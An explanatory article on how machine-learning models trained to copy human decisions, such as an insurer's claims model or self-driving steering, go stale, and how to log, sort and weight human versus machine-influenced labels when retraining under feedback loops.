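# Retraining systems that copy human decisions when the humans change or stop deciding

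## How a system that copies human decisions goes out of date

Much of the software that organisations use to handle cases predicts what a member of staff would have decided. An insurer's system pays a claim because an adjuster, the employee who assesses claims, would probably have paid it. A social network's filter removes a post because a moderator probably would have. A *copying model* is a machine-learning model trained to predict the decision a person would make in a given case. Machine learning usually relies on human judgement. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a review of papers that apply machine learning, classifies 73 percent of them as using human labels, among which it counts doctors' diagnoses.

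A model that copies human decisions goes out of date when the people it copies change how they decide, start following its suggestions, or move on to other work. The usual response is to retrain it on newer records, but those records come from a workplace that already uses the model, so they may no longer contain the independent human decisions that the old ones did.

### From decisions to a model

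A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. Adjusters read each claim and either pay it at once or investigate it. After some years the insurer has a large file of past claims, each with the adjuster's choice beside it. A claim, with its photographs, sums and customer history, is a *case*. The adjuster's choice is the *label*, the answer attached to a training example, and no later step checks whether it was right. In *fitting*, a computer repeatedly runs cases from the whole file through the model, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next output closer. *Deployment* puts the fitted model to work on new claims, which it sorts into "pay at once" and "investigate". *Retraining* means fitting the model again, wholly or partly on newer data, and deploying the result.

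Driving is an early example of a task automated by copying human decisions. According to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, programmers could control vehicles with if-then rules only in places like warehouses, where they could foresee the situations. A city street would have needed an almost infinite number of rules. Innovators then turned driving into a prediction problem by asking, "What would a human driver do?" They put sensors on cars, collected data from millions of miles of human driving, and linked the sensor data to the driver's steering, braking and accelerating. Much of what drivers know would also have been hard to write down. *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives the example of braking gently for passengers' comfort, one of thousands of small decisions in a drive.

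*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an unusually pure copying model for steering, built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The team mounted three cameras behind a windshield and recorded video together with the driver's steering angle. Each training case was a single video frame, labeled with the driver's steering command. From about 72 hours of driving collected by late March 2016, the team selected the stretches in which the driver was keeping to a lane. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the driver's commands, without labeling road edges in the video. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

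Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back, and a car trained only on those recordings would slowly leave the road. The team therefore generated shifted and rotated views of the road. For each view, it calculated a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. These commands served as labels in the same form as those from human driving, although no driver had chosen them.

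Once a product is on sale, its customers can supply data for retraining. In *The Trade-Off Every AI Company Will Face* (2017), Agrawal and colleagues described how Tesla collected records of its customers' driving and of the moments when they chose to take over from the car. A takeover is a different kind of label from ordinary driving because the driver is reacting to the machine.

### What a label can stand for

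When an adjuster enters "investigate", the entry records what that adjuster did, perhaps with forty claims waiting. The insurer may also treat it as what the adjuster would think right with more time and a colleague to consult, or as the correct answer, meaning that the claim really did need investigating. All three are the same on routine claims but often differ on difficult ones, and the insurer can't tell from the entry alone whether it matches the other two.

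The driverless-car company Waymo reported in *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* (2018) that imitating a large number of expert demonstrations does not produce a reliable driver. One reason, according to Waymo's *Imitation is not enough*, is that imitation gives the system no explicit information about what good driving is, such as avoiding collisions. A recorded steering command doesn't include the reason it was a good choice.

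Hou (2026), in *HumanDec*, measured how much copying people's answers differs from giving correct ones. Hou trained the same models on the same pictures, using either people's answers or the correct categories as labels. If an observer mistakes a degraded picture of a bear for a dog, a model that copies people should give some weight to "dog". Across 36 combinations of model, test condition and random seed, training on people's answers always predicted people's choices better, clearly so in 32. Training on correct labels produced the clearly more accurate model in 22 combinations, and training on people's answers did so in two.

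The advantage of models trained on human answers in predicting people did not carry over well to a separate experiment with other pictures and observers. Models trained on correct labels predicted human choices better overall in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were unclear. The models trained on human answers still matched an observer's particular mistake 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. People's errors seem to depend partly on the setting, so a system that copies their decisions may become less useful when the setting changes.

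It is just as hard to establish what people would judge right, because their answers depend on the question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some participants said only whether certain features were present, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers then applied the rule themselves. Others read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Participants who judged the rule itself found fewer violations, even though each rule consisted only of those features. For meals and pets, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the methods by about 20 percentage points on average. Models trained on the feature answers predicted too many violations in all four settings. An insurer that has clerks tick "receipt missing" and derives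 "investigate" from the ticks would probably end up with a stricter model than an insurer that asks adjusters whether to investigate.

### Four ways the labels fail

**Practice changes for outside reasons.** *Practice* is the way the people being copied currently decide. If the insurer raises the amount adjusters may pay without an inspection, or a new kind of staged accident appears, the adjusters adapt within days, but the model keeps predicting what they would have done last year.

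A model that copies human decisions can go out of date even when the facts about claims stay the same. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) separate prediction, which is information about the state of the world, from judgement, which is working out what each result would be worth. A model that copies decisions learns both together. A reader raised a similar point as an objection in the comments under the economists' 2016 article, arguing that a machine that predicts people's actions replaces their judgement, whereas one that predicts the state of the world leaves them to exercise it. The insurer's model can therefore go out of date because managers have become less willing to annoy honest customers, even if fraud is as common as before. In this situation the adjusters' newest labels are sound, but the old ones reflect the earlier judgement,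 so the insurer has to decide how much of the old data still applies.

**People decide with the machine's advice.** Next the insurer prints the model's suggestion at the top of every claim. An adjuster who would have investigated a doubtful water leak sees "pay at once" and pays. This is an *assisted decision*, one that a person makes after seeing the machine's output for that case. An *unassisted decision* is one that a person makes without seeing it. The database shows that an adjuster approved the claim, and the next model trains on that approval as though it were independent evidence that the previous model was right. Favouring recent labels, which makes sense after a change in the rules, does harm here because the model's suggestions influenced those labels. The approval alone doesn't show what the adjuster would have decided without the suggestion, which is what the insurer needs to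 know.

Adjusters may defer like this for good reasons. Agrawal and colleagues model a person who can oversee many kinds of decision but judges each less well the more kinds she oversees. She does best by concentrating on the decisions where judgement is worth most and leaving the rest to the machine, including some she would have made better herself. She keeps formal authority over those decisions, but the machine has the "real authority". The result is theoretical and gives no estimate of how often adjusters behave this way, but it explains why a conscientious department could produce thousands of approvals that involved very little judgement.

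**The machine decides and people stop.** The insurer lets the model pay claims on its own, and adjusters see only the claims the model marks "investigate". When the model pays a claim, the database records "pay at once" and the date. This entry is a *machine-made label*, the model's own output recorded as if it were a human decision. A successor trained on such labels can reproduce them perfectly even if adjusters would now decide those claims differently.

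Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so there was no human steering to copy from those miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which automatic labelling programs sort the fleet's data and the company retrains its models. Waymo built a separate AI critic to look for bad driving because, without one, it says the system risks "grading its own homework".

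An assisted decision reflects at least some human judgement, but if no adjuster read a claim, its record contains none, and cleaning the database cannot recover any. People have to make new decisions, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed having them label a random share of cases. But Agrawal and colleagues note that a machine can learn judgement only from a willing human trainer, and that workers have an incentive to sabotage the training if its purpose is to replace them.

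**The machine becomes better than its labellers.** A model can become more accurate than the adjusters it copies, because adjusters make different mistakes and training on thousands of their decisions averages some of those mistakes out. Suppose the insurer's model learns to catch inflated repair bills that most adjusters miss. The insurer then collects new decisions from experienced adjusters who have not seen the model's output. Where these adjusters miss an inflated bill, the model's correct answer is counted as an error, and retraining on their decisions would teach the model to miss such bills too. Collecting more of these labels would only make the problem worse, even though they are recent and independent, so the insurer needs a better standard than its adjusters' decisions.

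Driving has arguably reached this point in places. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compares rates of crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. Across four cities, the driverless cars' rate per mile was 68 percent below that of human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Results ranged from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Matching a human driver now looks like a modest goal for such a car. But a crash rate does not show which human decisions were bad. Some drivers are drowsy or impaired, and what an alert driver does at a given junction may still be a good label.

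### Drift and feedback loops

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases a system handles or in the right answers to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) divides drift by origin. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs, so this drift is external. A program that sorts patients by urgency may change when they arrive, in which case the hospital has caused the drift by using the program. A *feedback loop* exists when a model's output affects the data used to train its successor.

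At the insurer, a new kind of staged accident is ordinary drift, while the printed suggestions and automatic payments create feedback loops. A model can also surpass its labellers without drift or a feedback loop, even if the claims and the adjusters stay the same. Retraining on enough new labels can correct for ordinary drift. But in a feedback loop, each retrained model also changes the data for the next one, and whether the sequence of models settles down has to be calculated.

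*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision alters | An example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who appears among the cases | Customers leave after an investigation, and their later claims never arrive |
| Individual | What the person is really like | A customer whom the insurer paid without questions pads the next claim |
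| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | "Previously investigated" goes on the customer's record and counts against the next claim |
| ML model | Which examples enter the training data | The insurer finds out whether a claim was inflated only if someone investigates it |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | An honest claimant gives up during a long investigation, and the withdrawal becomes training data |

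Several of these loops can run at once. Storing automatic payments as labels is an example of the ML model loop. Advice to adjusters fits the outcome loop best, if the adjuster's decision is treated as the outcome. Pagan and colleagues also note that the ML model loop does not exist if new examples enter the training data regardless of what the system decided, however often the insurer retrains.

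Feedback loops are not always harmful. In one simulation of a recommendation service, a feature loop gradually corrected a system that initially underestimated one group's interest. But in another, a sampling loop shrank one group from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

The insurer cannot tell from its monthly totals which of these processes is at work. The same winter rise in the share of claims marked "pay at once" could have happened because the adjusters relaxed their standards, deferred to the model more often, or never saw the extra claims because the model paid them. To tell these apart, the insurer has to know who decided each claim and what that person had seen beforehand.

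## Sorting the labels by who really made the decision

The insurer should mark every label in its file as unassisted, assisted or machine-made before it retrains the model. It can't tell which from the name on a claim alone, because the same adjuster's name can appear on a claim she read closely before any advice existed, on one where she accepted the model's suggestion, and on one that the software paid automatically from her queue.

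If an adjuster enters her own view before seeing the model's suggestion, her first entry is an unassisted decision and any later entry is an assisted one. Both are worth keeping. A decision can also be assisted when the screen shows no suggestion. Once the model sends adjusters only the claims it marks "investigate", they know its output for every claim they receive, so their decisions on those claims are assisted.

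### What to log

The software has to record the circumstances of a decision as it happens, because the adjuster won't remember them a month later.

| What to log for each claim | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's output and version, including for claims where nobody sees the output | To compare people's decisions with the model's, with and without advice |
| Whether the adjuster saw the output, and in what form | To separate assisted from unassisted decisions |
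| When the output appeared, and when the adjuster made each entry | To tell a view formed before the advice from one formed after it |
| The adjuster's first entry and final entry | To see whether she changed her mind |
| How long she had the claim open | To find approvals too quick for anyone to have read the claim |
| The person or program that made the final entry | To pick out machine-made labels |
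| The date on which the adjuster first worked with the model | To allow for lasting changes in how she decides |

Logging that the advice tool was switched on is not enough, because people may still have decided without its advice. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that suggested replies to customer-support agents at a large software company. Even when it was working normally, agents with access to it received no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of their chats. During a breakdown, some agents lost the suggestions while colleagues who had signed in earlier kept them. A log of clicks would also be incomplete, because it would miss suggestions that agents retyped. The assistant's supplier counted agents as following a suggestion if they copied it or typed something very similar.

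The time a person spends on a decision is useful evidence mainly when it is very short. An approval three seconds after a long claim opens is suspicious, but someone who decides slowly may still be deferring to the system. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked people to tag passages of conversation by theme. Those who worked without advice took 54 seconds per passage on average, and those who saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4 took 66 to 79 seconds. The second group also answered a question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the difference. They followed the suggestions heavily but were no faster.

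### Old records without a log

Most organisations start logging only after the model is already in use, so they must sort older records by indirect evidence. Records from before the model's introduction are unassisted. A single cut-off date is often wrong for later records because access spreads gradually. At the software company, the average share of a support team with access to the assistant rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021. Training schedules and account records can show when each person got access, and outage reports can show when the advice was later unavailable.

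Automatic payments usually leave traces, such as a system account in the user field or hundreds of entries within the same minute. If the insurer can't tell whether an adjuster saw advice, it should mark the label as assisted. This may waste some good data, but it keeps the old model's output from entering the training data as independent human judgement.

### Labels from outside the organisation

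An insurer that buys labels has even less evidence of who made them. Many datasets come from crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and they may have a language model do the work without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates for written answers. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues reported that 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform for such work, said they used language models for open-ended questions.

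Velutharambath and colleagues then surveyed researchers about their own data. Of 155 respondents, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed machine-written answers. The share was 60 percent among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers had probably missed them. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

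The 44 researchers relied mostly on weak signs of AI use. Nearly two thirds mentioned a typical AI style, and as many mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Just over half of the researchers excluded the suspect answers, about a quarter kept them with a flag, and 14 percent treated them like any other answer. Many had tried to prevent AI use with warnings or by disabling copy and paste, but according to a 2025 follow-up by Veselovsky's group, such measures reduce machine-written answers without eliminating them.

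All these figures are for written text. A worker choosing between "pay at once" and "investigate" may be less tempted to delegate the decision, but the answer has no writing style that could show who made it.

A *watermark* is a more deliberate sign, a hidden statistical pattern that a text generator puts into its output. In one common scheme, the generator uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before it picks each word, and it slightly favours one half. A program with the key can then count the favoured words. A human text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations higher, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

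*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes how researchers at Google worried that their translation model would learn from its own translations on the web, so they started watermarking its output. Taori and Hashimoto give photo tags as another example of this problem. Some users type their own tags and others accept a program's, so a developer who later collects the photos from the web gets a mix of both.

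But a watermark needs a text long enough to hold a pattern, and a choice between two options is far too short. It also works only if the generator's owner has added one and lets others check for it. The alternative is a *detector*, a program trained to tell human from machine writing by its style. In the research that Velutharambath and colleagues review, both methods become much less reliable after someone paraphrases the text, and detectors trained on purely human and purely machine writing do poorly on text that a person and a machine wrote together. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate authentic answers from machine-assisted ones in this kind of data. In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) also say that it is difficult to keep machine-made content out of training data.

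For its own model, the insurer has a simpler method. It can store every output and compare new records with the store.

Unreliable detection also makes it hard to know how much new text is machine-made. Kolt and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a growing share of web content is machine-made, some of it by models trained on machine-made text. Estimates of that share depend heavily on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of new pages. If it catches 80 percent of machine-made pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones, the true share is (20 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 20 percent. If paraphrasing has cut the catch rate to 50 percent, the same count implies a true share of 33 percent. With the original catch rate and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it implies 14 percent.

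A code editor could in principle log which lines came from a model, but the figures people cite often don't measure this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, in which individual developers used 27 to 46 percent of its recommendations. This acceptance rate is not the share of finished code that came from Copilot, because programmers also write code without a suggestion and rewrite suggestions they have accepted.

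### Measuring the machine's pull by hiding advice

A log records which decisions people made with advice, but it can't show how often they would have decided differently without it. The insurer can find that out by hiding the advice on randomly chosen claims.

Suppose an insurer picks 1,000 of a month's 10,000 claims at random. The model produces its output for each one as usual, and the software stores it. The software then hides the output from the adjuster on 500 of these claims, chosen at random, and shows it on the other 500. The same adjusters work on both groups. Because the claims were split at random, any difference in how often adjusters agree with the model must come from seeing the output or from chance in the split.

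Adjusters agree with the model on 80 percent of the claims with hidden advice and on 92 percent of those with visible advice. The advice therefore raised agreement by 12 percentage points. The margin of error follows from the usual formula for two proportions:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.042

The true difference is probably between about 8 and 16 points. To halve the margin of error, the insurer would need four times as many claims.

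Adjusters would have agreed with the model on 80 percent of claims without seeing its advice, so the advice could create agreement only on the other 20 percent. It did so for 12 of those 20 points, or 60 percent. With samples of this size, the plausible range for that share is wide, from about 44 to 72 percent.

By the same numbers, out of every 100 claims with visible advice, adjusters would have agreed with the advice anyway on 80, agree because they saw it on 12, and disagree despite seeing it on 8. The advice therefore produced about 13 percent of the recorded agreements (12 of 92), but it's impossible to tell from a single record whether it is one of them. The 8 disagreements are better evidence of what adjusters think.

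This arithmetic assumes that advice never pushes anyone away from the machine's recommendation. A sceptical adjuster might investigate a claim because the software recommends paying it. If that happens on 3 claims in 100, the advice must have changed adjusters' decisions from disagreement to agreement on 15 others, or 75 percent of the would-be disagreements, to produce a net gain of 12. The remaining disagreements would then include three that the advice caused. Leaving sampling error aside, 60 percent is therefore the lowest share that fits the result.

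An adjuster who notices that the usual suggestion is missing may read the claim with unusual care, which would make the hidden group unrepresentative of ordinary unassisted work. Some of the 12 points may also come from claims on which the model was right and the adjuster would have made a mistake without it. The experiment measures how much people's decisions depend on the model, but the insurer needs cases with carefully established answers to learn whether that dependence improves the decisions.

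Schroeder and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind, with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In its main part, five people tagged each of 200 passages about health and vaccination, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Different groups worked with no advice, with a list of suggested tags, with a list labelled as coming from AI, or with the suggested tags already highlighted. The majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested tags without seeing them, and 81 to 87 percent when they were shown, depending on how they were presented. By the same calculation as for the insurer, the suggestions turned between 68 and 78 percent of the rejections into acceptances.

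Those percentages describe majorities, and a majority vote magnifies shifts in individual choices. If each person accepted a suggestion independently and with the same probability, raising that probability from 45 to 70 percent would raise the majority's acceptance from about 41 to 84 percent. The tags also required interpretation and the workers were not specialists, so suggestions might influence experienced adjusters less. But the workers were paying attention. They answered about 12 percent of test questions wrong, and that rate did not change significantly when they had advice.

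Agreement among people was a poor sign that they had decided independently. All five workers agreed on 8 percent of the suggested tags without advice, and on 38 percent when the tags were already highlighted. An insurer that has two adjusters check each claim and treats their agreement as confirmation would be misled if both had seen the same suggestion. The advice also changed the content of the data. The majority found "basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 passages without advice and in 19 with it.

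### When people decide differently even without advice

Hiding the advice on a claim removes its influence on that decision, but not any lasting effect that months of working with the model may have had on the adjuster. Suppose adjusters agreed with the model on 70 percent of claims before it went into service, and now agree on 80 percent when the advice is hidden. The experiment detects the 12 points that visible advice adds today, but the model may also have caused some of the earlier 10-point rise. That rise could equally come from new rules or different claims.

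In the customer-support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed such changes in a real workplace, using data on 5,172 agents and three million chats. The assistant was a language model that its supplier had trained further on the company's conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Only the agent saw its suggestions and could ignore them. Access to the assistant increased problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent, probably because the suggestions passed on the habits of their best colleagues.

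The top agents solved no more problems per hour than before. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly, yet their use of the suggestions rose about as fast as everyone else's. They may have accepted adequate replies to save the effort of writing better ones. This matters for retraining because the supplier kept using the top agents' chats as training data, and an agent who accepts a suggestion adds nothing new to that data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse during the study. Agents who joined later, and so started with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had. Harm to later models is a reasonable worry, but so far there is no direct evidence of it.

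When the assistant broke down and produced no suggestions, agents who had used it still finished their chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before its introduction. The advantage grew with months of use, and it appeared among agents who had followed the advice closely from the start but not among those who had often ignored it. The estimates are imprecise because breakdowns were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. Still, the agents seem to have learned from the assistant. Any log would record a chat from one of these breakdowns as unassisted, although the agent's way of handling it came partly from the model.

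Exposure to a system's suggestions might also make people's unassisted decisions worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had its help. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without the software. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

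The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. Zhou pointed out that the patients differed, that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that people with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

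van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a milder reading. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, which becomes dangerous only if nobody maintains the skill they need when the tool fails. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work with it switched off. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They also raised a difficulty for every experiment that hides advice. If working with AI weakens doctors' unassisted performance, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without it will exaggerate its benefit.

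A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but most of that rise disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. Neither change was statistically significant, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss.

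The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The insurer's situation is closer to the Polish one, because its adjusters handle a few claims with the model's advice hidden and see its suggestions for the rest of the week.

Adjusters who have worked with the model may therefore decide differently even without its advice. The insurer can still use their unassisted decisions as labels, but should store each one with the date that adjuster started working with the model. If the insurer introduces the model to one team at a time, it can also give similar claims, without advice, to adjusters who have used the model for months and to colleagues who haven't started, and compare their decisions. New rules and new kinds of fraud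 affect both groups, so a gap that opens between them after the model arrives is more likely to come from working with it.

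## Calculating what repeated retraining will do

Once the insurer knows which of its labels are unassisted, assisted or machine-made, it can estimate how quickly retraining will adapt the model to a change in practice. The estimate depends mainly on the *human share*, p, which is the weight of independent human judgement in the new training labels, from 0 to 1.

### The simplest case

Take one kind of claim, such as small water leaks. Let h be the percentage of these claims that adjusters would currently pay at once if they decided without the machine, and m the percentage that the model would pay. In each round the insurer puts a model to work, collects the labels that result, and fits the next model to those new labels alone. If each new model reproduces the percentage in its labels, then

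m(t) = p·h(t) + (1 − p)·m(t − 1)

In the experiment with hidden advice, the advice turned 60 percent of would-be disagreements into agreement. Where adjusters and the model differ, the labels therefore move 60 percent of the way towards the model, so p = 0.4, assuming that advice to pay and advice to investigate are equally persuasive. If the model also decides nine in ten claims alone and the insurer trains on all the labels, only the remaining tenth of the labels reflects any human judgement, so p = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

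Suppose a new rule leads adjusters to favour paying 80 percent of small leaks at once, up from 50 percent. The model starts 30 points behind. With p = 0.4, the next model pays 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 percent, the one after that 69.2 percent, and the third 73.5 percent. Each round leaves 60 percent of the previous error. For any p, subtracting h from both sides of the formula gives

m(t) − h = (1 − p)·(m(t − 1) − h)

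so a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ of the original error remains after n rounds.

Practice may also move steadily, by d points each round. Call the model's lag just after retraining L. By the next retraining, practice has moved on and the gap is L + d, of which retraining leaves the fraction 1 − p. The lag stops growing when L = (1 − p)(L + d), which gives

L = (1 − p)·d / p

| Who decides the claims | p | Rounds to halve an error | Error left after 12 rounds | Lag behind moving practice |
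|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusters, without advice | 1 | Gone after one | 0% | 0 |
| Adjusters, with advice | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2% | 1.5d |
| The model decides nine in ten, adjusters the rest without advice | 0.1 | 6.6 | 28% | 9d |
| The model decides nine in ten, adjusters the rest with advice | 0.04 | 17 | 61% | 24d |
| The model decides all | 0 | Never | 100% | Grows by d each round |

For an insurer that retrains monthly, 17 rounds take almost a year and a half. At p = 0 the formula reduces to m(t) = m(t − 1), so the model never adjusts to the change, however often the insurer retrains it.

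Leaving out the machine-made labels would raise p from 0.04 back to 0.4, provided that adjusters still see every kind of claim. The formula applies to each kind separately. If the model pays all small leaks automatically while adjusters decide all burglaries, the average p may look high enough even though p is zero for leaks.

### Stable points

The insurer's formula is a simple case of a general theory. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that arise once it is in use. The model is a *stable point* if no other model would fit those data better, so retraining on them returns the same model.

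Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is how sharply the error measure curves upwards around its minimum. A sharp curve pins the best model down firmly.
- β is a limit on how fast the slope of the error measure changes when the data or the parameters change.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if two different models each go through a round of use and retraining, the distance between them is multiplied by at most εβ/γ. If ε, which measures the model's influence on its data, is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1 and repeated retraining converges on a single stable point from any start. For the insurer, with squared error as the measure, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 1 − p. The factor is then 1 − p, as in the simple formula, so retraining converges for any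 p above zero.

Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the model's prediction alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. A navigation app could behave a little like this. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that drivers leaving a concert may jam the route the app predicted would be fastest.

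A stable point need not be correct, or even the best available. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose it would land heads 70 percent of the time if nobody predicted anything, and every point by which the prediction exceeds 50 percent adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. The stable prediction is 75 percent, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. But a prediction of 83 percent has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although the true chance is then only 77 percent, because the higher prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Someone who wanted to know about the coin itself would want the 70 percent figure, which neither prediction gives.

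Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to check because doing so requires only one model and the data it produces. To find the model with the lowest performative risk, a developer would have to know what data every other model would produce. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable models lie close to the lowest-risk model when the model's influence is weak and the error measure is well behaved. Outside those conditions they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and refers to a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk.

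In the insurer's formula, when p is above zero, the only stable point is current practice, which may be mistaken. When p = 0, every model is a stable point, including one that pays every fraudulent claim. The insurer therefore cannot treat a lack of change between successive models as evidence that they are accurate.

### When the model's influence is strong

Many real loops are too strong for that condition. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can still recover useful information from them. In Hardt's main example, a video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with long predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer. On average,

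watch time = s + b × prediction

Here s is the *stable signal*, the part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and b is the strength of the loop.

The site fits its next model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the square of the prediction. Such a penalty is a form of *regularisation*, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. The best prediction under this penalty is the average watch time divided by 1 + λ, so the update rule is

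next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + λ)

The rule has one fixed point, s / (1 + λ − b), and each round multiplies the distance to it by b / (1 + λ). The site can always make this factor smaller than 1 by choosing a large enough λ. The fixed point is proportional to s, so the predictions end up ranking the videos by their stable signals, however small these are. The rule holds even if the model changes how often people see each video, as long as every video still gets some views.

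For example, suppose video A has a signal of 2 minutes, video B has a signal of 1 minute, and b = 1.5. The first model wrongly predicts 10 minutes for A and 20 for B. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit and B stays ahead. With λ = 3, A overtakes B in the fourth round, and the predictions settle at 0.8 and 0.4 minutes. By then visitors watch the videos for 3.2 and 1.6 minutes, so the ranking is right but each prediction is a quarter of the true figure. Hardt also concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers.

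A site that only orders its videos can work with a ranking, but the insurer needs to know how likely a claim is to deserve payment. The insurer's loop has s = p·h and b = 1 − p, so it converges without a penalty if p is above zero. Adding a penalty λ would move the model away from practice. The model would settle at p / (p + λ) of the correct distance from zero, or from whatever baseline the penalty pulls towards. With p = 0.04, a penalty of 0.04 halves that distance.

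Hardt also shows how to measure the strength of a loop from two updates. Subtracting one update from the next cancels the stable signal, so each change in the predictions is b / (1 + λ) times the change before it. Suppose the insurer's last three models, fitted without a penalty, predict payment for 60, 64 and 66.4 percent of small leaks. The changes are 4 and 2.4 points, so b = 2.4 / 4 = 0.6 and p = 0.4. The signal p·h is 64 − 0.6 × 60 = 28, so the insurer can calculate that current practice is 28 / 0.4 = 70 percent without hiding advice from anyone.

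With these figures it could go straight to the stable point, as Hardt suggests, instead of waiting for more rounds. But this makes sense only if b is below 1. For the two videos, the stable point without a penalty is s / (1 − b), which is −4 minutes for A and −2 for B. If the system made those predictions, retraining would produce them again, but watch times can't be negative, and the predictions rank the videos in the wrong order.

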